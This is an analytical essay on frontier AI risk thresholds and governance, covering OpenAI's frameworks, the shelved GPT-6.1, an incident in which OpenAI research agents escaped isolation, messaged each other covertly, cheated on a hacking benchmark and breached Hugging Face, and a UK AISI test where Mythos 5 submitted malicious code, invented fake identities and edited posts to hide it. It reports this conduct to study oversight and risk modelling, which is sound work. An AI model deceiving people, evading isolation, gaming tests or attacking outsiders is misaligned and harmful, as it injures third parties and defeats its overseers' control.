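OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of its framework by early December. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, and says the company is still working on a framework for this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out protections for research, internal use and release. These posts are more recent than the 2025 framework, but they don't replace its levels or decision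 rules.

This matters most for AI self-improvement. If an OpenAI model reached the Critical level for self-improvement next month, the published rule would still be to halt until the company had specified a Critical standard. Staff would again have to decide what that standard should require while a valuable model was on hold. One argument for letting companies set their own thresholds is that they do so before they know which result they will want. OpenAI lost that advantage with Astra because it had not specified the Critical standard, the hardest part, beforehand.

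The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, shortly before Astra approached the threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains. Even if it did disband the team, the Astra rating shows that somebody was still running the tests. The rating does not show whether those people had as much influence as before.

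### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model fell short on safety. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it did badly when the company tested its alignment. Compared with earlier models, it was likelier to deceive people and to exceed its authority when pursuing a task.

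Those faults would be a nuisance in a weak model, but in a model that can break into well-protected systems by itself, they could cause another Hugging Face breach or something much worse.

The limit that stopped GPT-6.1 concerned what a model tends to do, whereas most laws and policies use thresholds for harm, risk, capability or compute. A model can fail a test of its tendencies without being any more capable than the one already on sale. Such tests are also easy to change. OpenAI had updated some of its alignment evaluations on 22 September, according to the change log of the system card published with GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026). The card now also gives Astra's results on the new versions, which allows a meaningful comparison with other models given the same tests.

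Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one making it. A company that can shelve a model on its own judgement can also release one that way. The same people made both kinds of decision within a month, and the public learned about GPT-6.1's faults only because OpenAI chose to disclose them.

### OpenAI's second harm threshold

In May 2026 OpenAI published another document, written to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. This document sets a much lower threshold for harm.

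| | Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Human harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | More than 50 deaths |
| Financial harm | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | $1 billion in property damage or losses |
| Must come from a single incident | No | Yes |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, cyber, manipulation, loss of control |
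| Highest cyber level | Critical | Tier 3, in almost the same words |

The casualty figure in OpenAI's compliance document is slightly narrower than the one in California's law, because it counts deaths but not serious injuries. An attack that killed 30 people and seriously injured 200 would exceed the law's figure but not OpenAI's. The difference may matter little in practice, because the document presents its figures as examples of severe harm and the law's definition applies anyway.

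OpenAI explains that the Preparedness Framework sets out its own approach to the most serious risks and can go beyond what the law requires, so it may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI (2026) called the older framework "the foundation" of that approach when it announced the new document. The higher bar lets a company focus on the worst disasters, as does Anthropic's plain meaning of catastrophic risk.

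Keeping two documents also separates the promises California can enforce from those it probably can't. The compliance document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53. It applies mainly to released models, and its cyber tiers include no list of required safeguards and no instruction to halt development. The rules that slowed Astra in August came from the voluntary framework. A watchdog repeating the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint would now have a harder case, although it could point out that OpenAI says the two documents together set out its practices.

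The harm thresholds are very different, but their capability thresholds are almost the same. A model that can do $1 billion of damage should need less skill than one that can do hundreds of billions, yet Tier 3 is almost identical to Critical, and Tier 2 closely resembles High. Tern could carry out its attack on the water utility from Tier 2. OpenAI seems to have kept its existing capability levels and attached the legal figures to them, so the harm threshold has little influence on how OpenAI rates a model. This is not necessarily dangerous, since a Tier 2 model can still have strong safeguards.

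The overlap may also conflict with Europe's Code of Practice, which requires at least one risk tier above the level that a company's models have reached. If Astra is Critical, it has almost certainly reached Tier 3, and OpenAI's published document has no Tier 4 for cyber. OpenAI describes that document as a summary of its European safety framework, so the full text may contain a higher tier, but if it doesn't, OpenAI needs to add one.

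### Whether the threshold constrained OpenAI

The April 2025 critique advised readers to assume that OpenAI would do whatever its leadership wanted, and called it doubtful that the advisory group or the board could successfully object. Astra's release is consistent with this view. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran the tests, chose the safeguards and declared them sufficient, and there is no public sign that anyone with the power to stop the release disagreed.

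If OpenAI had only wanted permission to sell Astra, it could have rated the model High, because the words "many" and "hardened" in the definition of Critical left room for that. It instead gave Astra the worst available rating, which brought stricter duties and a good deal of alarming publicity. The rating could also be seen as an advertisement for a very powerful model, but that wouldn't explain why OpenAI warned customers that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

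Some of the changes since July were responses to the Hugging Face breach, not to the threshold. OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause to the breach. Constantin reports that the company had not been monitoring the model involved because it underestimated what the model could do. This explains much of the new monitoring. The clearest effects of the threshold are the pause in Astra work that began on 7 August and the extension of monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The restrictions on Astra's cyber functions are probably also an effect of the threshold, although OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each release since February.

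Nobody outside OpenAI knows when Astra would otherwise have come out, so the length of the delay is unknown, but it cannot have been ruinous if the whole process took less than four weeks. Because of the threshold, OpenAI spent money and held back part of a product, but there is no evidence yet that the threshold could make the company give up a release it badly wanted.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is better evidence that it will accept a large cost, but it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which it considered better aligned. Refusing to release the original Astra would have left customers with Sol. A harder case would be a model that was far ahead of its competitors and passed its alignment tests, but had safeguards that skilled attackers could still defeat. Under the published framework, the chief executive would decide whether to release it, with no stated limit on the risk.

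## Harm before release: the Hugging Face breach and a British test

OpenAI decided to release GPT-6 Astra and to shelve GPT-6.1, but it made no release decision about the model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, which it had built only for research. In July 2026, that model broke into Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, during an internal test, so a check at release would have come too late to prevent the breach. Later that month, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5 to a small group of customers.

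### How the breach unfolded

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the research model Internal Model 1 and describes it as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. During training, OpenAI ran many agents, copies of a model that each work through a task without supervision. In many of these runs, OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. On 12 May, one agent left a note for the others on a shared company system, and two weeks later an agent reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May.

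On 4 July the agents' activity disabled the shared system. Security staff fixed several weaknesses and rebuilt it, but the people in charge did not know the agents had been using it to communicate. OpenAI then resumed its hacking tests, and by 8 July the agents were exchanging messages and using the internet again.

The test they were taking, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that involve turning a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on these tasks pooled their work and searched other companies' systems for answers. By 11 July they had broken into Hugging Face, but this did not improve their scores. Most of the agents had already obtained an answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grader would also check how they had found it.

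The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, in OpenAI's own systems. Agents running on Sol copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the agents could have changed the company's private source code, but that Hugging Face found no sign of changes to the public models or datasets.

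Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the agents got in. OpenAI connected the alarm to the attack the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

### What OpenAI had switched off, and what it knew

OpenAI was testing how dangerous its models could be, so it left off many of the protections it gives customers, including safety classifiers and automatic review of an agent's actions. That is a normal way to measure a capability. But OpenAI also did not run its system for monitoring models' written reasoning during these tests. The company now says the current version of that system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

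OpenAI later found that the standard ChatGPT setup can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. A release check on a fully protected product could therefore have been reassuring while OpenAI ran a much more dangerous version of the same model internally.

In its own accounts, OpenAI does not quite admit that it underestimated the model, although Constantin's article on the company's safety rules puts it that way. OpenAI said on 18 August that its monitoring had focused on the work it "considered the highest-risk", which evidently did not include these tests. On 26 August it conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals should have led to a faster response. Both statements suggest that the company misjudged where the danger was.

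The capability ratings didn't help much. OpenAI had rated Sol as High for hacking, but its account of the breach gives no rating for Internal Model 1. Under its framework, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce risks during development only for Critical models. If Internal Model 1 was also High, the framework required its main safeguards only before release, and OpenAI did not intend to release it.

It may have been Critical, because the agents found and combined several unknown flaws at two companies, which resembles the framework's description of a new attack strategy carried out from a general instruction. However, the agents worked as a group, and OpenAI says that sharing discoveries let them achieve much more than any agent could alone. A rating based on single agents would therefore have understated the danger.

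The general danger was public knowledge by May. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, points to the ExploitGym paper, published on 11 May. It reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed 157 of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 120. OpenAI had helped to run those tests.

Anthropic added a 24-hour review before letting staff use Mythos Preview more widely as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Before the July breach, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* had concluded from this that testing before deployment could not be the main way to control such models. It recommended releasing them in stages, monitoring them live and renewing permission to use them.

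This harm was clearly foreseeable. OpenAI could not have predicted which flaws its agents would use or which company they would attack, but under the manhole case, where nobody had to foresee the explosion, only the kind of harm had to be foreseeable. Here, that was an agent trained to hack getting online and hacking somebody, and agents had been getting online since May. The managers who handled the July outage didn't know that, but courts usually treat what employees learn in their work as known to the company.

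Monitoring would also have been cheap compared with the likely harm. Suppose the tests used $1 million of computing and a breach would cost the two companies $10 million. At OpenAI's estimate of 20% of the computing cost, monitoring would cost $200,000. Learned Hand's rule would justify that expense if monitoring lowered the chance of a breach by more than two percentage points. After the events of May and early July, it is easy to argue that it would have.

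### The British test

UK AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks and ran it 122 times. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and Sol took the other two.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

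The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July a general security alarm detected unusual data leaving the institute, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI published its findings a week later.

Unlike OpenAI's agents, these did not escape. AISI had given them open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' hacking filters to see what the models could do. The institute admits that a mistake in some of the instructions led agents to believe there was no permitted way to solve the challenge. This explains only some of the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

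Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%). This rate probably overstates how often the model would take such actions on its own, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for other agents, and later agents found and used them.

AISI says it did not expect behaviour this severe. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Willison, a software developer, found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had combined open internet access with disabled filters.

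Willison made this criticism in hindsight, but the dates support it. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action in AISI's test. By then any competent tester had reason to think that an agent stuck on a hacking task might attack outsiders. The institute already limited internet access in its other kinds of test, so the precaution was familiar and probably easy to apply. The method was new, since nobody had seen an agent invent people to deceive a real maintainer without being told to, but an attack on outsiders was foreseeable.

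Anthropic also had some notice, since it already feared Mythos 5's hacking ability and had described milder forms of recklessness in earlier safety reports. But its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for hacking, so no capability rating under that policy obliged it to act on what it knew. AISI stresses that nobody can buy the models in the configurations it tested. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that invited customers get Mythos 5 without the safety classifiers built into the public model, Fable 5. This makes AISI's setup less unusual than it first sounds.

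### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 may have thought the whole thing was a simulation, so the institute tested this explanation by recreating the situation with simulated targets. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also attacked in many situations where it answered, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

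UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) also reports that telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. This is strong evidence against the defence that the model attacked only because it sincerely believed nobody was there, since the correction should then have reduced the attacks.

These were still simulations, and Mythos 5 may have suspected it. The researchers advise treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has written that the test isn't real. I agree, especially for a release decision. A company that dismissed every such result could never learn anything bad about a model from a simulation. A model that can convince itself that real people are fictional is also dangerous for that reason alone.

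Anthropic published its own analysis the same day in October and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness of the test explains it, the newer models might behave just as badly in real work.

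### Near misses as evidence

Earlier cricket balls had landed on the quiet road without hurting anyone, but they still made the later injury foreseeable. American courts also let an injured person use similar earlier incidents to show that a defendant knew of a danger.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems. All four happened in tests run by the same outside partner, which had told Claude it had no internet access and then connected it by mistake. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to publish a malicious package in the main public library of Python software. Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing before release.

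Anthropic found the first three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of one in 47,000. Any single run was very unlikely to go wrong, but a company that does 141,000 runs should expect a few failures. The fourth case dated from January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, in transcripts that the first scan had missed. If somebody had noticed it in January, everyone could have had a warning six months before the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

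These incidents show that agents will sometimes attack outsiders, but they are much weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose such an incident happens once a month and typically costs $10 million. If one in ten is ten times worse, and one in ten of those is ten times worse again, a billion-dollar incident will happen about every eight years. If the proportion at each step is one in a hundred, a billion-dollar incident will happen only about every 800 years. Half a dozen small incidents are too few to show which proportion is closer to the truth.

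These incidents are also evidence only that similar dangers were foreseeable. After July 2026, no developer can plausibly claim that it could not foresee a hacking agent breaking out of a test, but the breach is little evidence that a developer could foresee a model helping someone with a biological weapon.

### Measured against the legal definitions

Neither incident came anywhere near a legal harm threshold.

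| Test | Hugging Face breach | British test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | Not met | Not met |
| Conduct on SB 53's list | An autonomous cyberattack | An attempted autonomous cyberattack |
| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Disputed; a state official said no | Probably not |
| OpenAI's thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not met | Not met |

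Under SB 53, a model's deception counts as an incident only if the model deceives its developer, so Mythos 5's deception of a stranger did not count. The law also places reporting duties on developers, so an outside tester such as AISI has none. Europe's Code of Practice was more likely to require a report of the Hugging Face breach, because the intrusion into OpenAI's own research servers was probably a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report within five days.

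An incident can reveal a catastrophic risk without causing a catastrophe, because SB 53 defines the risk by what a model might do. In 2017 attackers hid destructive code called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The code spread worldwide and did about $10 billion of damage, by the White House's estimate. Mythos 5 attempted the same general kind of attack, and OpenAI's agents could have altered the code of a site that much of the AI industry relies on.

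The harm stayed small partly because the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and destroying data would not have helped them do that. A criminal group with the same model and the same lack of safeguards might have wanted to destroy data. The Hugging Face breach is therefore better evidence of what somebody could do with a stolen or badly protected model than of a model causing a billion-dollar disaster on its own initiative, though SB 53's definition covers both.

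### The European investigations

The European Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before it gained its enforcement powers (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). It asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

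The Commission's planned investigations of both companies could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described by Stanciuc. They would cover the incidents in the companies' own tests, not the one at AISI. The Commission also wants to know whether the agents hit any organisations based in the EU.

The companies' best defence is that the AI Act exempts research done before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers this kind of testing, and OpenAI never meant to sell Internal Model 1. There is also a policy reason for the exemption, since a company that had to satisfy regulators before every test would run fewer safety tests as well as fewer reckless experiments.

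People familiar with the matter, however, told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act gives this view some support, because it requires developers of the most advanced models to assess systemic risks, including loss of control and hacking, that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that won't help the Commission much, because the phrase describes deliberate trials outside the laboratory and neither company meant its agents to leave it.

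The Commission probably has a better case over Sol than over Internal Model 1. Sol's agents took part in the breach, and if OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe in July, the company had a duty to assess that model's risks. OpenAI could still reply that the version being tested lacked the safeguards of the version on sale, and that the breach happened before the Commission could enforce anything. The second point is weaker than it looks because the duties had applied since August 2025.

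If the exemption does cover the breach, the Act has a serious gap. A developer could keep its most dangerous model for research and never release it, and the Act would not require the developer to give the AI Office an assessment of it, even after the model had broken into another company. The Code of Practice would fill some of that gap, but only for companies that chose to sign it.

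## Proposals to put numbers on acceptable risk

SB 53 defines how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic, and the EU's Code of Practice requires each company to decide how much risk is acceptable. Neither sets a maximum acceptable probability of disaster for a release. The half-point limit that Tern's developer applies is invented, and no company policy described so far contains such a limit. Researchers have been trying to supply one, but they have made more progress on calculating risk than on deciding how much to allow.

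### The Berkeley thresholds

In February 2025 Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, which advises companies and governments on where to set such thresholds. It covers risks familiar from company policies (weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human oversight, manipulation and deception), but also toxic content, discrimination and mass unemployment. The researchers included the last three because harm that builds up slowly can become intolerable too. California's rule does not cover such harm because it applies only to single incidents.

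One proposal is to set "good, not perfect" thresholds, starting with cautious limits now and revising them later, because good data may not exist until a disaster happens. To stop small increases in risk from accumulating, developers would compare their models with what people can do using the internet and textbooks, not just with existing models.

They also suggest how to handle uncertain results. A developer can require its average estimate of uplift to fall below the threshold or, more strictly, require the top of the confidence interval to do so. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they suggest running a larger trial. The trial of Claude Opus 4 had very wide margins of error and would have failed the stricter test.

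The recommended thresholds are mostly in words. These are some of them, in shortened form.

| Risk | A model crosses the threshold if it |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | is substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific literature and manuals |
| Cyberattacks | can help create new or highly sophisticated attacks, or puts new kinds of target within reach |
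| Autonomy | can copy itself or escape, or substantially speeds up AI research |
| Deception | substantially and persistently deceives its evaluators about its abilities or safety |
| Unemployment | can displace so many jobs, without measures such as a basic income, that large groups have no means to live |

The researchers offer templates and leave the numbers for others to set. One describes a model that accelerates AI development by "y%" with a "z%" increase in the likelihood of losing control. They define "substantial" as more than detectable, and give a 10% improvement in one quality, such as accuracy, as an example of a detectable effect that might not be significant. A company could still dispute whether a 30% improvement is substantial. Opus 4, which raised planning scores 2.5-fold in Anthropic's trial, would probably have crossed the weapons threshold under any interpretation of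 "substantial". Crossing a threshold does not always mean a ban, since some thresholds call only for stronger risk management.

The researchers would also leave a margin of safety by setting the limit at "substantial" rather than "severe" risk. For a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, the threshold could be halfway to a human expert's ability. They want this margin because risk estimates are uncertain, testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, and cheaper computing lets more people retrain open models. They also consider safeguards unreliable, so they say some thresholds should be set without taking safeguards into account.

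Ignoring safeguards makes sense for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. For a closed model, safeguards determine much of the risk. Tern, for example, adds ten times as much risk without its safeguards as with them. A threshold that ignores this difference gives Tern's developer no reason to build good safeguards.

A deeper problem is that the researchers call intolerable risks "absolute" and say no benefit could justify them, but also want thresholds to reflect likelihood. Any capable model has some tiny chance of helping with a massacre. Unless all releases are banned, the limit must therefore be a probability above zero, and whoever sets it has decided the benefits are worth that chance.

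### From a threat model to a probability

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has developed one of the most detailed ways to calculate such a probability. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt gets through every stage, and the damage if it does.

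They first estimate these for a world without AI, mainly from incident reports and statistics. They then ask experts how a model would change each one. Nobody can observe that change directly, so they tie the question to test results. For example, they might ask how likely a criminal group using the model would be to write a particular piece of malware if a certain programming task were the hardest the model could solve.

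The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then answer again, giving a best guess and a plausible range. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer repeatedly draws random values from those ranges and redoes the multiplication, which produces a spread of possible risks instead of a single figure. One risk model can take the experts up to a month of part-time work, so SaferAI has also experimented with using language models in the experts' role.

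To check the first step, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert for review. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that the estimates aren't arbitrary, though one reviewer spotting planted errors doesn't show that the other nine were right.

Here is the method applied to Tern and the water utility, with invented numbers.

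| Input | Without Tern | With Tern, no safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups that try | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group each year | 2 | 2.5 |
| Chance of getting into the office network | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of getting from there to the control systems | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of then doing $1 billion of damage | 4% | 4% |
| Successful attacks to expect in a year | 0.02 | 0.06 |

For numbers this small, the last row is almost the same as the yearly chance of an attack. Tern therefore raises that chance from about 2% to about 6%, as in the simpler calculation in the first section. If its safeguards prevent nine-tenths of the increase, Tern adds 0.4 percentage points.

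Breaking the attack into stages also shows where precautions would help most. If the utility halved the chance in the second-to-last row by keeping manual controls ready, it would halve the whole risk, including the part unrelated to Tern. Murray and colleagues consider such comparisons one of the main uses of a risk model.

The chance that criminals succeed in doing the damage is the most uncertain input, because they have rarely got that far. Suppose three experts estimate this chance at 1%, 4% and 16%. The table shows what the developer should do under three limits on added risk.

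| Chance of doing the damage | Risk Tern adds | Limit of 2 points | Limit of 0.5 points | Limit of 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | Release | Release | Release |
| 4% | 0.4 points | Release | Release | Hold back |
| 16% | About 1.5 points | Release | Hold back | Hold back |

Tern is the same model in every row and column. With a limit of half a point, the decision depends on which expert the developer believes.

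If each of the three experts is equally likely to be right, Tern adds about 0.7 points on average. That is above the half-point limit, although the middle estimate is within it, because the high estimate pulls the average up further than the low one pulls it down. A limit is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether it applies to the best guess, the average or the top of the range.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

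Murray and colleagues convert aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours to one in 114,155 years of continuous flight. Regulators based this limit on the danger passengers already faced rather than on a theory of how much death is acceptable. They started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight-hours, attributed about a tenth of those accidents to faults in the aircraft's systems, and divided the result among roughly a hundred possible catastrophic failures.

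The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses two benchmarks for reactors. The chance of serious core damage should be below about one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the chance of a large early release of radiation below one in 100,000. These goals guide its decisions but are not strict legal limits.

Such numbers can be tested against experience. The world's power reactors have run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, and five cores melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 years of operation, more frequent than the American goal, although the reactors differed greatly in design. Airlines get evidence much faster because they fly tens of millions of hours a year.

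AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, and frontier models change every few months. They also face opponents who adapt. A criminal who fails at one stage of an attack will try another way in, whereas a mechanical fault in an aircraft doesn't change to avoid inspection. AI developers can therefore adopt the industries' methods more easily than they can reach the same confidence in the results.

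### What the modellers have not solved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts. Several co-authors had worked on the Berkeley thresholds or SaferAI's method, so the difficulties it lists come from people who want quantitative modelling to succeed.

Most models treat their inputs as independent, which can distort their estimates. Suppose modellers think Tern is equally likely to be an excellent hacker, which gets through each of two stages 35% of the time, or a mediocre one, which gets through each 5% of the time. The average is 20% for each stage, and multiplying the averages gives a 4% chance of getting through both. But if Tern is excellent at one stage, it is excellent at the other too. The correct figure is therefore the average of 12.25% (35% × 35%) and 0.25% (5% × 5%), which is 6.25%, more than 50% higher. Modellers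 could estimate such connections, but a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs to consider. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also lists these dependencies among the main obstacles, along with missing historical data and being unable to test in realistic conditions.

A calculation also covers only the scenarios that someone has thought of. Workshop participants concluded that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk, which can't show that a model is safe. The Berkeley researchers recommend stricter limits when an assessment covers fewer scenarios. If attacks on water utilities made up a tenth of all the billion-dollar attacks that Tern could enable, a 0.5-point limit for all such attacks would leave 0.05 points for water, and Tern's risk for water would be eight times that.

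Extra detail may make a risk estimate worse. If experts are guessing at every stage of an attack, dividing it into thirty stages instead of three can give what Jackson and colleagues call a "false sense of accuracy". Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulation captures uncertainty about the average damage but not the full range of outcomes, so it probably understates the risk where a few rare attacks would do most of the harm.

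The hardest problem is validating the models, because there are no past AI catastrophes to check them against, as insurers check flood models against past floods. The workshop's partial solutions were to test single stages with uplift trials and to check whether the conclusions hold when the inputs change. Participants disagreed about using language models in place of human experts. Few people understand both AI and a field such as sabotage, but using AI to judge the danger of AI could be circular.

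There was more agreement that the field should use several different models of the same risk, as climate scientists do. If two models' estimates of Tern's danger differ tenfold but identity checks rank above slower responses as a precaution in both, the developer still learns something useful. It would need to know much more to say that the risk is below half a point.

### Expert forecasts

Another approach is to ask forecasters for the final probability directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events). It defines a global catastrophe as the death of over a tenth of the world's population, now more than 800 million people, within five years.

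| Median expert's chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The median expert's overall estimate of a 0.3% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 works out to between one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 a year. The American goal for a large radiation release, added up over the country's 94 or so reactors, comes to about one in 1,000 a year. The two yearly chances are therefore roughly the same, although one is for the death of a tenth of humanity and the other is for one bad nuclear accident somewhere in the United States. The AI figure is a forecast, and no legislature has voted to accept that risk.

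The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) asked four leading AI models similar questions. The models' median forecast was 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by 2050, three times the human experts' figure for that date. Individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The highest came from GPT-6 Astra, which makes the worry about circularity more concrete.

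Estimates of the chance of catastrophe depend heavily on how it is defined. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the public gave 35%. That death threshold is close to California's, but the damage threshold is a hundred times higher.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used a definition between the two, counting harm as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or something intangible such as the collapse of democratic norms. The survey covered 272 specialists from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). On average, they put the chance of such harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, assuming no new precautions. MIT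 notes that this would be intolerable under most established risk frameworks.

These results are hard to reconcile with the other survey, in which experts gave at most a one-in-four chance of even one event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. The results differ partly because MIT counted gradual harms as well as single events, and because it reported means, which a few very high answers can raise, while the Forecasting Research Institute reported medians. A regulator could cite one of these expert surveys to call AI risk tolerable, or the other to call it intolerable.

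A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much danger that model would add. Forecasts of this kind estimate the danger from all AI over decades, so even a perfect one would not be enough to make that decision.

### Risk tolerance in companies' frameworks

In late 2025 SaferAI also examined what companies had promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it oversees that work. The last column below gives the score for analysis, which includes setting thresholds.

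| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Best existing answer to every criterion | 54% | 39% |

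The last row shows that much of the shortfall is avoidable, since a company could reach 54% by copying its competitors' best commitments. The exception is risk analysis, where copying would get a company only to 39% because no company has done it well.

All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. OpenAI and xAI put figures on severe harm, but no company combined severity with a probability or explained how it had arrived at its risk tolerance. None set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

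SaferAI's scores measure written promises, so a careful company with a short document scores badly. AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that ranked third. It also promotes the quantitative methods that it marks companies down for lacking. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that ranked first. None of this affects the finding about probabilities, which anyone can check by reading the documents.

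Meta scored highest for defining its risk tolerance, with 22%, because its framework started from outcomes. It listed the "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent", such as the fully automated takeover of a well-defended corporate network. For each outcome, it described scenarios that could lead there and the abilities a model would need. This is a good start, and it amounts to the first half of the calculation for Tern. Meta said it hoped people would learn to quantify risks and benefits, but it gave no probabilities.

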